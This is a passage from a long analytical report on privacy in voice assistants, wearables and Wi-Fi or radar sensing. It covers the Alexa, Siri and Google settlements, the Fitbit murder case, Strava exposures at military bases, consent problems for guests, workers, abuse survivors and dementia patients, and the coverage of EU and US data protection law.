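Enforcement is the weakest part of the present system. Nebeker and colleagues say that most agreements have no process for enforcing a ban on re-identification, and that the usual penalty is the loss of funding. That may deter a university researcher, but not a data broker that doesn't rely on grants. Better consent forms can't fix this, because participants have no control over their data once others have a copy.

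Even strict rules for publicly funded research would not cover most wearable data. According to Schuetz and colleagues, the largest datasets are proprietary, so the companies that own them largely decide who else can use them.

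## Where the records go and who uses them

The company behind a speaker or watch usually receives its records first, but other people often see them later. Contractors have listened to voice recordings, jurors have examined a murdered woman's step counts, and journalists have followed soldiers' runs around their bases. These people usually get a short clip, a total or a list of times rather than the raw signal, and that is often all they need.

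### What Amazon kept from Alexa

When someone asks Alexa a question, Amazon saves the recording and creates a written transcript. The US government alleged that Amazon had kept children's recordings indefinitely by default since at least May 2018, according to the Justice Department's *Amazon Agrees to Injunctive Relief and $25 Million Civil Penalty*. It also alleged that Amazon had told users they could delete their recordings, transcripts and location data, but sometimes failed to delete everything when they asked.

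The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, alleged that Amazon deleted files from some databases but kept them in others, where it could still use them. A parent might delete a child's question in the app, see it disappear from the list and have no way of knowing that a copy remained elsewhere.

Amazon denied breaking the law, as The Christian Science Monitor reported in *Amazon will pay $25 million in FTC child data-privacy fine*. Amazon said that it had discussed its children's service with the FTC before launch, required verifiable consent from parents and let them choose whether it kept any recordings. These claims could all be true even if the deletions were incomplete. Amazon settled, so no court decided whether it had broken the law. The law firm Constantine Cannon (2023) dates the settlement to 19 July 2023.

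Amazon agreed to pay $25 million and to delete children's profiles unused for 18 months, unless a parent asked to keep them. It must also honour deletion requests and explain how long it keeps voice and location data. The order bans Amazon from using deleted recordings to develop its products. Without such a ban, a company could train a model on a recording, then delete the recording and lose very little.

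### Sending a recording and saving it

Until 28 March 2025, some owners of Amazon's speakers could turn on a setting called "Do Not Send Voice Recordings", which made the speaker convert each request to text itself and send Amazon the text instead of the recording. BGR's *You Can No Longer Stop Alexa From Sending Voice Recordings To Amazon* reports that the setting worked only on three Echo models, in the United States and in English.

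Amazon removed the option not to send Alexa voice recordings to its cloud shortly before introducing Alexa+, its new AI assistant. It said that generative AI depends on the cloud's processing power, and that customers can still choose not to save their recordings. That choice protects customers by limiting how long Amazon keeps the audio, but Amazon still receives it. The Conversation (2025) reported that people who choose not to save recordings lose Alexa's personalisation features.

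Under the old setting, Amazon received the text of what people asked but not their voices, which can reveal more than the words.

Amazon emailed the affected customers two weeks beforehand. The notice apparently went only to people who had turned the setting on, according to Popular Science's *Alexa is about to send everything you tell it to Amazon*. That was reasonable to a point, since nothing changed for anyone else, but owners who had never heard of the setting lost the chance to use it before finding out that it existed.

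### Contractors and accidental recordings

Companies need people to listen to some recordings because a speech model can't detect all its own mistakes. A reviewer plays a clip, types what was said and notes whether the speaker used the wake word. The company then trains the model on the corrected examples. Accidental recordings are the ones people least expect anyone to hear, but they are especially useful for training. A detector that mistakes "a letter" for "Alexa" learns to ignore the phrase only if someone has labeled it as a mistake.

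Apple and Google each faced a class action, a lawsuit on behalf of many people, over such recordings. Siri users said they hadn't known that humans were involved (Courthouse News, *Judge approves $95 million Apple settlement over Siri privacy case*, 2025). The plaintiffs in the Google case alleged that Google Assistant recorded people who had not said "Hey Google" or pressed a button, that sounds such as breaking glass or a smoke alarm could start a recording, and that some recordings went to unauthorised contractors (Rijo, *Google's $68m Assistant privacy settlement wins final court approval*, 2026).

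| | Siri | Google Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Settlement | $95 million | $68 million |
| Final approval | 22 September 2025 | 13 October 2026 |
| Who could claim | Owners whose device activated by accident during a private conversation | Buyers of Google devices, and people recorded by mistake |
| Payment | About $8 per device, up to five devices | Estimated $18–56 for buyers and $2–10 for people recorded |
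| Company's position | No admission of wrongdoing | Denies wrongdoing |

A judge who approves a settlement decides that the deal is fair, not that the company did what the plaintiffs alleged. In *Lopez v. Apple, Inc* (2025), in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the class covers people whose private communications Apple obtained, or shared with third parties, through an unintended activation over more than ten years. That definition determines who gets paid but doesn't establish how many such recordings Apple made.

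The number of claims doesn't settle this either. iDrop News' *Apple’s $95M Siri Settlement Payouts Are Arriving* reports a payment of $8.02 per device and a total payout of about two thirds of the $95 million, which implies roughly eight million devices. The claimants had a financial reason to remember an accidental activation, and few could have proved one.

In the Google case, the people whose conversations were at issue will get less than the people who bought the equipment. In 2022, the court let buyers sue as a group over broken promises about the product, but refused to certify groups for people recorded by accident or people whose recordings had reached a human reviewer, which left those with privacy claims less bargaining power. After about $22.7 million in lawyers' fees and $1 million in costs, about $44 million remains for 1.49 million claimants, an average of just under $30 each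 before other expenses.

Users also accused Google of using accidental recordings to target ads at them, according to Insurance Journal's *Google Settles Google Assistant Privacy Lawsuit for $68 Million* (2026). This would be the most serious use of the data, since a private conversation recorded by a speaker would have become part of a commercial profile. The case ended before trial, so this remains an allegation. Apple has said it never sold Siri data or used it to build marketing profiles.

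Apple stopped using people's recordings for human review by default in 2019 and asked users to opt in, but only after people outside the company had learned about the listening. In the Siri settlement, it agreed to delete individual recordings from before October 2019 and to publish a page explaining what it stores from people who opt in, according to *$95M Apple Siri Settlement, Approved by Court, Resolves Class Action Lawsuit* (2025). Heise's *Siri lawsuit* reports that Apple had already deleted those recordings.

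### What a crude log reveals

*Xfinity's new WiFi Motion feature turns your router into a police informant* (Radauskas, 2026) drew attention to Comcast's right to disclose, to the police or in litigation, a list of times at which something moved in a hallway. Such a list looks harmless compared with a voice recording, which is obviously personal. Suppose a flat's motion log shows the following over a month:

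| Pattern in the log | Likely meaning | Another possibility |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from 07:45 to 17:50 on weekdays | The resident is at work | The resident is ill and lying still |
| Nothing from 23:30 to 06:40 | The resident is asleep | The resident is out |
| Movement at 14:10 every Wednesday, while the resident is at work | A cleaner or a visitor | A pet or a neighbour |
| Movement around 03:00 on most nights after the 12th | The resident has begun sleeping badly | A guest is staying |

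None of these conclusions is certain, and a single entry proves almost nothing. The log becomes informative through repeated entries and whatever else its reader knows. An employer who has the staff rota can tell whether the resident was supposed to be at work. A divorce lawyer may care only about the Wednesday entries, and someone planning to burgle the flat needs only the first row.

Cruder data is also easier to keep and pass on. A device that records one number a minute produces 1,440 a day. A year of readings fits in a small file that anyone can open in a spreadsheet, without an AI model or any knowledge of radio waves.

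How long a company keeps its records matters as much as how firmly it resists police requests for them. Companies often defend disclosure by saying that the law compels it, which is a good defence when an officer brings a valid court order. But if a company deletes each log entry after seven days, an order on the tenth day will recover nothing from the first three. A seven-day history in the customer's app doesn't show that the server deletes anything after a week.

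### A Fitbit in a murder trial

Connie Dabate died at her home in Connecticut on 23 December 2015. Her husband Richard told the police that an intruder in camouflage had chased her into the basement, shot her and tied him up. Detectives warned him that electronic records would easily contradict a false story. The Connecticut Supreme Court's *State v. Dabate* (2025) lists what the jury could reasonably have found, much of it in the form of timed events:

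- At 8:46, she left for the gym.
- At 9:18, she came home because the class had been cancelled. She then phoned her mother, posted on Facebook and messaged a friend.
- At 10:05, the Fitbit on her hip stopped registering steps.

Her movements conflicted with the time her husband gave for the shooting and with his claim that she had run from the intruder. The Independent's *Court upholds murder conviction in Fitbit murder case despite missteps by prosecutor* puts the time difference at about an hour. The jury convicted him, and the court sentenced him to 65 years in prison. He maintains his innocence.

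The Fitbit was only part of the evidence. A police dog found no scent of a third person, the husband's DNA was on the gun, and he was expecting a child with another woman. Even without the tracker data, the victim's phone calls and posts show that she was alive after 9:18. The tracker was particularly useful for the minutes when she wasn't using her phone.

The defence argued that the Fitbit's time stamp might be wrong, as NBC Connecticut reported in *Fitbit Testimony Heard In Richard Dabate Murder Trial*. On appeal, it challenged the expert, Keith Diaz of Columbia University, who had seen only one page, with minutes in one column and steps in the other. He had not tested the victim's device, and he couldn't explain the secret algorithm that turns movement into steps.

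In March 2025, the Connecticut Supreme Court ruled that the trial judge was entitled to admit the data. Diaz had compared the same model's counts with people's actual steps and found it very accurate, especially when worn on the hip. Other researchers had tested it too. An expert can show that a device is reliable without knowing how it works inside. The court left it to the jury to decide how much weight to give the single page of data.

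This reasoning is sound for steps, because a researcher can check the count against video. It is weaker for time stamps, because a tracker can count steps correctly while its clock is wrong. It would not justify the same trust in everything a wearable reports. Sleep trackers can mistake lying still for sleeping, so their records could be used against a suspect who truthfully said he was lying awake at 02:00. The risk is greater where no expert has to explain the margin of error. In 2021, Wisconsin's highest court upheld a trial judge's decision to admit Fitbit data without expert testimony.

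The case also shows that a wearable's record can be used against someone who never wore the device. Connie Dabate's tracker helped to convict her killer. She could not be asked whether prosecutors might use her data, though most people would probably say she would have agreed. In another household, the same kind of record might expose an affair or an innocent person's secret.

### Running routes around military bases

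Strava, an app for sharing runs and bike rides, has exposed sensitive locations in two ways. One, in January 2018, was a world map that combined the routes of all users who had not opted out. Nathan Ruser, an Australian student, noticed that US bases were "clearly identifiable" on it. Fortune (2018) explained that so many people exercise in North American and European cities that their routes merge, but where almost nobody else wears a fitness tracker, the bright lines belong to soldiers and aid workers.

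Strava had removed the names and combined the runners' data, which protects someone running in London. It doesn't work when the sensitive fact is true of everyone in the group. If all 50 runners in a stretch of desert live on the same base, a map of their combined runs reveals the base even if it doesn't show who ran where.

Later exposures have mostly involved individual profiles that users left public. On 13 March 2026, a French naval officer recorded a 7-kilometre run aboard the aircraft carrier Charles de Gaulle, and the newspaper Le Monde used it to find the ship's precise position in the Mediterranean. The ship's presence in the region was already public knowledge. Task & Purpose, an American military news site, notes that France had announced the deployment and that carriers aren't especially hard to track. Newsday (2026) reports that the commander briefed reporters by video on the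 day of the run.

In Britain, reporters found nearly 520 people who had shared their routes at military sites. Layton writes that 110 of them were at Faslane, the home of the country's nuclear missiles, and that the reporters traced one person to a particular submarine. Sky News' *'It beggars belief'* (2026) quotes the official reply that the forces take the security of their personnel very seriously and keep their guidance under constant review.

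The most serious exposure came to light in August 2026. Sky News found more than 1,300 Strava users who had logged workouts at military sites in the region covered by US Central Command, which includes the Middle East (Task & Purpose, 2026). The United States was fighting Iran at the time. *76%跑步轨迹与伊朗轰炸点重合 8年前漏洞暴露美军坐标* (2026), from the Chinese outlet Red Star News, reports that 76% of the runs at one air base in Jordan began or ended at the same block of living quarters. Iran aimed missiles at that block, and an attack on the base on 17 July killed three American soldiers.

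The evidence doesn't establish that Iran used Strava to target its missiles. Runs start where people sleep, and an enemy would want to hit those places, so strikes would land near the start of runs even if Iran had never opened the app. It could have found the buildings on satellite images. The investigators say Iran has not confirmed using the data, and an unnamed US official denied that data tracking played an important part in the attacks. The 76% figure does show that it takes little work to find where a group of people live.

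An expert at the defence institute RUSI told Sky News that Strava had been a "very well-documented intelligence-gathering vector" for over eight years (RUSI, *Strava users sharing sensitive data from US bases targeted by Iran*, 2026). US Central Command has acknowledged threat reports about commercial location data (Dawn, *Pentagon says US military personnel reportedly being targeted using location data*, 2026). Such data can come from ordinary phone apps, so making soldiers' running profiles private would solve only part of the problem.

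Strava says it takes privacy seriously, offers settings that limit who can see an activity, and changed its map after 2018. The users chose to post their runs, and the Pentagon had banned location-sharing apps in combat areas in August 2018. But hundreds of people who had strong professional reasons and orders to be careful still left their data public. Civilians don't have that training or those orders, and their runs usually start at home.

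### Steps for money

Insurers and employers can get wearable data by paying for it. UnitedHealthcare, a large American health insurer, launched a programme called Motion in 2016 with the chip maker Qualcomm, for people insured through their employers. Members wore an activity tracker and earned money towards their medical costs. Under the terms it advertised in 2018, they could earn more than $1,000 a year by meeting three daily goals:

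| Goal | What the member had to do | Minimum data needed to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Walk 500 steps within seven minutes, six times a day, at least an hour apart | Six start times and step counts |
| Intensity | Walk 3,000 steps within 30 minutes | One half-hour total |
| Tenacity | Walk 10,000 steps in the day | One daily total |

The last column is calculated and does not describe what UnitedHealthcare received. It shows that a sensible health goal can require much more revealing data than a simple one. The frequency goal rewards people for not sitting all day, which is good medical advice. Verifying it requires data on roughly when the member got up from their desk. A tracker could check the goal itself and send only "goal met", but the insurer would then have to trust the device.

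Defenders of such programmes usually argue that people opt in. Members who declined Motion kept their insurance and earned nothing, which is much better than a penalty. Still, someone on a low wage will find $1,000 a year harder to refuse than a well-paid manager will. A person too ill to walk 10,000 steps may also earn less from the programme than a healthy colleague while having higher medical bills.

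An insurer already knows members' diagnoses and prescriptions from their claims, so it may learn little about an illness from step counts, though it learns more about members' daily lives. An employer would learn even more, because it usually has no medical records. A sudden drop from 9,000 steps a day to 2,000 could mean an injury, depression, a difficult pregnancy or a tracker left in a drawer. A manager who saw only the totals would have to guess the cause, and the employee might never find out what the manager had concluded.

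## Consent from people who did not choose the sensor

The company behind a home sensor usually asks only the account holder for permission, so guests, cleaners, spouses and patients with dementia often get no choice about it. By contrast, members of UnitedHealthcare's step-count programme could refuse the tracker and keep their insurance.

### What valid consent needs

To consent, a person has to know that the sensing is happening, understand what it can reveal, have a real choice and be able to withdraw. A blood test meets these conditions fairly easily because the patient sees the needle, hears what the laboratory will look for, can say no and can stop the nurse halfway.

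Continuous sensing may give no visible sign, and Restuccia (2021) warned in *IEEE 802.11bf: Toward Ubiquitous Wi-Fi Sensing* that people may not realise a network is tracking them. Telling them once may not be enough, because people are likely to forget about sensors they hardly notice, as Lahr, Schulze and colleagues (2025) point out in *Ethics of Sensor-Based Surveillance of People with Dementia in Clinical Practice*.

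It is hard for people to understand what they are consenting to because nobody knows at sign-up what a model will infer later. The people who let researchers record their breathing in 1995 could not have foreseen a model that detects antidepressant use. Even present uses are often buried in long forms. Eversdijk, Habibović and colleagues (2024), in *Ethics of Wearable-Based Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest Detection*, reviewed 43 articles to prepare for a wrist device that would call for help when the wearer's heart stops. According to some of the articles, patients rarely read consent forms and can't negotiate them, so anyone who objects to one clause has to go without the device.

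A sensor may also measure several people when only one has signed the consent form. Eversdijk and colleagues note that a doctor can learn a lot about a patient's partner from the patient's sleep and activity data, though the partner may not have agreed to share that information. A wearer can take off a watch, but Lahr and colleagues observe that someone who no longer wants a room sensor to measure them may have to stay out of its range. Usually only the account holder can change the settings.

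One answer is dynamic consent, which lets people pause the recording or delete data afterwards, for instance in an app. For the person who has the app, this is much better than signing a consent form once, but the partner asleep beside them still has to ask that person to pause the recording or delete the data.

### Guests and children

Companies largely leave guests' privacy to the host. *Interdependent Privacy in Smart Homes* (2025) examined the English-language privacy policies of major smart-home brands. The policies that mention bystanders typically do so in an obscure disclaimer meant to make the device owner responsible for them, and they give the owner almost no practical help. To be honest with a dinner guest, a host who uses Comcast's WiFi Motion would have to say that the company may disclose a record of the evening's movements in a lawsuit. Few hosts would say this, and a guest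 who heard it would be unlikely to leave.

Guests' feelings about sensors depend largely on how well they know the owner. *Investigating Bystander Privacy in Chinese Smart Home Apps* (2026) summarises earlier research in which temporary visitors and people who didn't know the owner often felt uneasy, while friends and relatives tended to worry less. But a friend who trusts the host may know nothing about the company that receives the data.

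Some owners consider their visitors' privacy. *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron* (He, Lei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 domestic workers in Britain who used smart cameras or speakers both at work and in their own homes. Some told visitors where the cameras were or turned devices off when guests came, and one put stickers on the front door to warn passers-by. Many said that being watched at work had made them more careful at home, so they are probably more considerate than most owners.

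Young children can't give valid consent, so their parents decide for them. This seems reasonable for a baby's breathing monitor. But if the sensor stays in the bedroom, it may later record when a 15-year-old comes home and whether anyone else is there. The teenager then wants privacy from the same parent who agreed to the sensing.

Some parents in the British interviews also asked workers they employed to check what children, mostly aged 6 to 12, had said to a smart speaker. One worker felt this intruded on both her and the child. Children don't always gain more control as they grow up. Another participant's father had bought the family's cameras and was the only person who could manage, share or delete the recordings.

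### Domestic workers

The same 18 workers had far less control in their employers' homes. One live-in nanny had cameras in her bedroom in an earlier job. Her employer saw on camera that a colleague was using a phone, demanded to check it, and slapped the colleague. When the employer later demanded the nanny's phone, the nanny handed it over at once.

AI features added to the pressure on workers. Some feared that alerts about a crying baby would be used to measure how quickly they responded. One found a former worker's name still stored on a smart speaker and wondered how much data about her own routine would remain after she left.

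Employment agencies could have helped negotiate limits on monitoring, but workers said that agencies offered little or no privacy training and mostly sided with employers. Contracts used vague terms such as "CCTV", which could cover a camera that also analyses sound. Several migrant workers felt unable to refuse a heavily monitored job because they might lose their visa or future placements, so a clear consent form would not by itself give them a real choice.

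Not every worker objected to every camera. Many saw the footage as useful evidence in a dispute, and one persuaded an employer to move a camera from the bedroom to the living room. In their study, He and colleagues did not interview employers or agencies or inspect the devices, so their findings show how workers experienced the monitoring but not what the software recorded.

In *Regulation, Power, and the Compliance Paradox*, Albayaydh, Flechais and Zhao (2026) looked at whether a new data protection law had changed such monitoring in Jordan. They reanalysed 30 interviews from 2022, the year before the law, and carried out 28 more in 2025, including 16 with people from the first round. The 2025 interviews were with seven domestic workers, seven employers and 14 policymakers, labour law experts and activists.

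In 2022, employers of domestic workers in Jordan commonly justified cameras as a safety measure. By 2025, they often argued that cameras were legal because the law did not forbid them at home. The workers still had little say. One whose employer had installed a camera said, "Nobody asked me." Objecting is risky because domestic workers can't resign or change employers without their employer's written approval.

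Albayaydh and colleagues call this a compliance paradox, because a law meant to protect privacy gave employers a new justification for monitoring. Some employers use this argument in the interviews, but the interviews are weaker evidence that the law itself increased monitoring, since households also acquired more devices over those three years and only seven employers took part in the second round.

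Both research teams heard mainly about cameras and speakers. Radio sensors would spare workers the humiliation of having an employer share footage of them, but would also defeat the small ways workers protect themselves. One worker in Britain stood with their back to the camera to send private texts, and others lowered their voices near speakers. Turning away doesn't hide a person from radar, and a movement log could show every break.

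### When a partner controls the account

For people with an abusive partner, the main danger may be the person who controls the sensor. In *It's the Equivalent of Feeling Like You're in Jail*, Stephenson, Almansoori and colleagues (2023) interviewed three survivors and 17 advocates who support survivors in the United States. The interviewees described 39 cases in which abusers had misused connected devices.

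Cameras and hidden location trackers were the most common tools, but five participants described abusers who used activity logs or alerts from alarms, garage doors or motion-activated lights to follow someone's movements in and around the home. None of the patterns in the study involved Wi-Fi sensing, but a motion history from a router could reveal similar information without extra equipment.

Some survivors had originally agreed to the device. Couples had bought cameras together to watch a child or pet, and one partner later used them to spy on the other. Consent to the first purpose doesn't cover the second, even though the same camera can serve both.

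Withdrawing consent can be difficult even after an abuser has moved out. One survivor who still lived in the family home couldn't remove the former partner's account from the video doorbell without his password, and learned that the divorce court would have to decide who controlled the smart light bulbs.

Withdrawing consent can be dangerous for someone who still lives with an abusive partner. The abuser may get an alert when a device goes offline, or notice that it is gone, and then replace it or become violent. In one case, police helped a woman remove a tracker from her car, but another appeared within days, and she eventually found about ten. Some survivors decide it is safer to leave a device running and be careful about what they say and do around it.

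A record of who viewed the data would help survivors prove what was happening. Stephenson and colleagues found that devices rarely provide such a record, and an abuser who shares the account may be able to delete it.

Wearables create similar problems. The UK domestic abuse charity Refuge reports that abusers have used watches and rings to monitor step counts, location and fertility data. One woman left her smartwatch behind when she fled, but her abuser used linked cloud accounts to find her emergency accommodation.

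*Refuge data reveals 78% rise in tech and economic abuse referrals*, from Today's Family Lawyer, reports that referrals to Refuge's specialist team rose from 542 to 967 in the year to March 2026. The team also deals with economic abuse, which 43% of the people referred had experienced, so the 78% rise doesn't measure how quickly sensor misuse is growing. The rise still makes it more important for support workers to ask about devices. NO MORE's *Lessons from the Frontline* warns them not to assume that a survivor is safe just because nobody else is physically there.

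### What older people want

The case for radio sensing is much stronger in care. Falls killed an estimated 842,000 people worldwide in 2023, and *HOMER* (2026), a paper on tracking people with radar, notes that 71% of them were 60 or older. A person who can't get up needs someone to find them quickly. *Reliable Quasi-Static Post-Fall Floor-Occupancy Detection Using Low-Cost Millimetre-Wave Radar* (2026) points out that a wearable alarm may break in the fall, while furniture or poor light can keep a camera from seeing the person. Radar works in the dark and can monitor a bathroom without filming anyone undressed.

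Schoenfeld, Trimboli and colleagues (2025), in *Engaging Older Adults to Guide the Development of Passive Home Health Monitoring*, asked 112 people in the New York area, nearly all over 60, about sensors that take no pictures. Participants completed a survey and joined group discussions between 2018 and 2022. They were more willing to accept several sensors in a room when ill than when healthy:

| Room | Increase when ill |
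|---|---|
| Kitchen | 1.75 times |
| Living room | 2.65 times |
| Bathroom | 3.41 times |
| Bedroom | 3.66 times |

These figures are probably odds ratios, given the statistical method. If 20% of people accepted several sensors in the bedroom when healthy, the odds of acceptance would be 20 ÷ 80 = 0.25. Multiplying by 3.66 gives odds of about 0.92, so about 48% would accept them when ill.

About 80% of participants said they would regularly share the data with family or with doctors and other health professionals. But in the discussions, they worried greatly about privacy and losing their independence. Earlier research found that older people hide difficulties at home because they fear having to move out. Most of the participants were university graduates who lived independently, and they were imagining the sensors rather than living with them.

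People who reject a camera have not agreed to everything that radar can infer about them. In *Patient and public involvement in the co-design and assessment of unobtrusive sensing*, members of the public who advised researchers disliked the idea of bedroom cameras and worried that people would forget to put on wearables. The researchers therefore chose Wi-Fi and radar to monitor breathing and other signs. Someone may accept these sensors to get help after a fall but not want a nightly test for Parkinson's disease.

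People who live with sensors have mixed feelings about them. One 79-year-old man in *Experiences with home monitoring technology in older adults with traumatic brain injury* called the motion detectors in his home "spying", but kept them partly because they reassured his family. He may have been acting out of consideration, but a family's worry can also make sensors hard to refuse.

Sensors can help people stay at home, but they can also give others reasons to intervene. *Adopting and embedding home sensors in social care* describes a man with worsening dementia who refused all home help but could keep living alone because of sensors. It also found that activity data sometimes raised new concerns. A family that learns about every restless night may start to think a nursing home would be safer, even if the nights were just as restless before the sensors were installed.

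### Relatives, room-mates and dementia

Dementia makes consent harder to obtain just as monitoring becomes more useful. Lahr and colleagues explain that Swiss law allows relatives to decide for a patient who can't, and that this role justifies giving them some of the sensor data. They add that relatives may be curious about things the patient would rather keep private. For example, a daughter may need to know that her father has fallen, but not how often he goes to the toilet.

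Relatives' approval is a poor guide to the patient's feelings. In *Understanding acceptance of contactless monitoring technology in home-based dementia care*, Dutch and German family carers found none of the sensor types unacceptable, even cameras that hid people's faces. But in *Between empowerment, patronization, and surveillance*, people with dementia and family carers mostly saw technology that recognises emotions as disempowering, especially without the person's consent. One man with dementia said constant filming would make him want to go somewhere else. The studies covered different technologies, so they don't prove that relatives are more permissive than patients.

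Consent from people with dementia may also need renewing, because their understanding can change from day to day. The review *Enhancing Enrollment and Adherence in Long-Term Wearable Research on Dementia* recommends regular checks on whether people still understand and want to take part. Someone who forgets why a device is there may become anxious and break it. This may be the only way that person can still refuse, though carers can easily treat it as a technical problem. A sensor that nobody notices causes less distress but also makes this kind of refusal less likely.

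A radar that covers a whole shared room measures both residents, and one resident's family can't consent for the other. A pressure sensor under one mattress avoids most of this problem but can't detect a fall across the room. Lahr and colleagues cite a false-alarm rate of 32% for such a sensor on a geriatric ward, and over 50% for radar in nursing homes. Every false alarm at night may bring in a nurse and disturb both residents.

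Lahr and colleagues prefer sensors that don't identify people, such as radar, but in a nursing home the room number usually reveals whose data it is.

### The opt-out paradox

Restuccia argued in 2021 that people should be able to opt out of Wi-Fi sensing, but that opting out would require reliable identification. *Toward Integrated Sensing and Communications in IEEE 802.11bf Wi-Fi Networks* (2022) makes the same point. To exclude someone, a network has to compare everyone who passes against a stored record of how that person affects the signal. People who opt out must therefore provide the data that would let others recognise them, and every café or station that honours their request needs a copy.

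Errors would make such a list hard to use. Suppose 50 people have opted out, and the system has the 10.8% equal error rate mentioned earlier. It would miss Anna on about 11 of every 100 visits and record her anyway. If its mistakes were independent, the chance that it would confuse a stranger with at least one person on the list would be

1 − (1 − 0.108)⁵⁰ ≈ 99.7%.

The system would ignore almost everyone. Even with a 1% false-match rate, it would wrongly ignore about 40% of people who had not opted out. Its operator would therefore have a strong reason to make matching stricter, which would cause the system to miss more of the people who had opted out.

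Restuccia also asks whether people could fool identification by impersonating someone else. A home motion alarm would miss an intruder who successfully imitated a resident on the opt-out list.

If Anna and Ben walk through a room together, their bodies affect the same signal. Even software that recognized both of them perfectly might be unable to delete Anna's part of the signal without losing Ben's.

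If a network kept data only about people who had opted in, nobody would have to register to be left alone, but the network would still have to analyse strangers long enough to establish that they hadn't opted in. The network can avoid this only if people can switch off sensing for everyone in the room, because then it doesn't have to recognise anyone.

### Which remedies would help

He et al. propose a sound when AI analysis begins and a display in the home that shows which sensors are active, both protected so that employers can't tamper with them. These signals would help a new cleaner, or a survivor who suspects a device, find out about the sensing. But they wouldn't let either of them stop it, and they wouldn't help a neighbour behind the wall. The signals could also conflict with good dementia care. The public advisers who rejected bedroom cameras also didn't want sensors to look or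 behave like an Amazon Echo, because that might distress the person being monitored.

A guest mode, which pauses sensing or limits what the device keeps, gives visitors more protection. Using it on a fall detector adds little risk, since the visitor can call for help if the resident falls. He et al. want guests and workers to be able to check that the mode is on and see when someone changes it. But an employer who wants to monitor a live-in worker is unlikely to leave it on all year, and an abusive partner may retaliate if someone else turns it on.

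Asking for consent room by room fits what older people say they want, especially if the consent also has an end date. Someone who accepts a bedroom sensor after an operation may not want it once they recover. He et al. also recommend banning surveillance in domestic workers' bedrooms and bathrooms. This rule is fairly easy to check for cameras but harder for Wi-Fi, because a router in the hall and a television in the living room may sense someone in a bedroom between them.

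Limiting what a sensor can be used for seems the most useful remedy in care. A fall detector needs to report that someone is lying on the floor, but it doesn't have to store data about their breathing or sleep. Eversdijk and colleagues give a similar example of a watch that sends its location only when it detects a cardiac arrest. These limits also protect visitors and roommates, without the device having to identify them.

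People soon find other uses for a sensor. In *Informing existing technology acceptance models*, some family carers wanted to monitor paid carers because they feared misconduct, while some paid carers thought cameras could prove their innocence. A device that keeps only data on falls can't settle a dispute about misconduct, so both sides may want it to keep more.

A ban on identifying people by their bodies would protect people most in public places, such as a café whose router could otherwise be used to recognise customers. It would also rule out an opt-out list that recognises people by their bodies, so lawmakers would have to choose between the ban and the list. The ban would protect people much less in private homes, because a motion log can still reveal the movements of a cleaner who works there alone every Tuesday.

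## What the law covers and where it stops

European law restricts systems that recognise people by their bodies, whether they use cameras or Wi-Fi. In the United States, protection depends much more on who holds the data and which state the person is in. Both give a record of movement alone less protection than a fingerprint or a diagnosis, and their rules often don't cover people who sense each other at home.

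### Is the signal personal or biometric data?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A person is identifiable if the company or someone else has a way to identify them and is reasonably likely to use it, even if the information doesn't include a name or a face. The GDPR clearly covers a motion log stored under a customer's account and a radar recording from a numbered room in a nursing home.

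Recordings without an account or a room number are harder to classify. In *EDPS v SRB* (September 2025), an EU agency had given code numbers to comments from bank shareholders and creditors, kept the key, and sent the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that such data can be personal for the organisation with the key but not for a recipient who has no realistic way of identifying anyone. By the same reasoning, nameless wrist recordings might be anonymous for a university but personal for a watch maker that holds named recordings of the same people.

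In November 2025, the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed adding a similar test to the GDPR's definition of personal data as part of its Digital Omnibus package. A company that couldn't identify the people in its data would not have to treat the data as personal, even if another company could identify them. The EU's governments announced their position on 21 October 2026 in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Their text keeps the present definition, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The privacy group noyb still objects to the text and, in *AI* (2026), accuses the governments of "creating massive loopholes for AI". The Council has yet to agree on a final version with the European Parliament, so the existing definition applies for now.

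Biometric data is a narrower category with stronger protection. The GDPR defines it as data from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics that allows or confirms their unique identification. A walking pattern fits this definition if a system such as BFId uses it to recognise someone. A breathing rate of 15 breaths a minute doesn't, because millions of people share it. The GDPR forbids using biometric data to identify people unless an exception applies, such as their explicit consent. A café would therefore need such an exception to recognise its customers from Wi-Fi signals, but not to count them.

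The AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, defines biometric data more broadly. Its definition, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, doesn't require the data to identify anyone uniquely. The Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* point out this difference and list gait, keystrokes, heartbeats and electrocardiograms as behavioural biometrics.

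Illinois has the best-known American biometric law, the Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008. It requires a company to get a written release before it collects a biometric identifier, and people can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. But the law counts only retina and iris scans, fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of hand or face geometry as biometric identifiers.

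The law's list of identifiers doesn't include gait or the way a body disturbs a radio signal. The law also protects information derived from an identifier, but only if that identifier is on the list, so a WhoFi signature wouldn't qualify. The law expressly excludes height and weight, which would help a company that argued its software recognises people mainly by their build. A shop that negligently took fingerprints from 10,000 customers without a release could owe them $10 million, but it would probably owe them nothing under this law for recognising them by their walk.

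The law might still cover one radio system. Braga and colleagues identified people by the hand each held above an antenna, which a plaintiff could call a scan of hand geometry. The company would reply that it measured a radio channel, not the shape of a hand. A closed list of identifiers gives companies certainty about what they may do, but it becomes outdated. When Illinois amended the law in 2024 to limit damages, it did not add any identifiers.

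California and Washington use non-exhaustive lists that explicitly include gait. The table compares how the laws would probably classify two kinds of data linked to a person's account.

| Law | Gait pattern that identifies someone | Breathing rate that can't identify anyone by itself |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Biometric | Not biometric, but possibly health data |
| EU AI Act | Biometric | Probably biometric |
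| Illinois biometric law | Probably not covered | Not covered |
| California privacy law | Biometric | Not biometric |
| Washington health data law | Biometric | Not biometric, but covered as a vital sign |

### Is it health data?

The GDPR also restricts the use of health data, which it defines as personal data that reveal something about someone's health. The Court of Justice reads such definitions broadly. In *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), it considered a Lithuanian rule that put the names of some officials' partners online. A partner's name can indirectly reveal a person's sexual orientation, so the court held that the names needed the same protection as information about sexual orientation.

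The court applied similar reasoning to health in *Lindenapotheke* (2024), a case about a pharmacy that sold medicines through Amazon. It ruled that a customer's order was health data even if the medicine needed no prescription and might have been for someone else. The court required only a certain degree of probability that the customer would take it.

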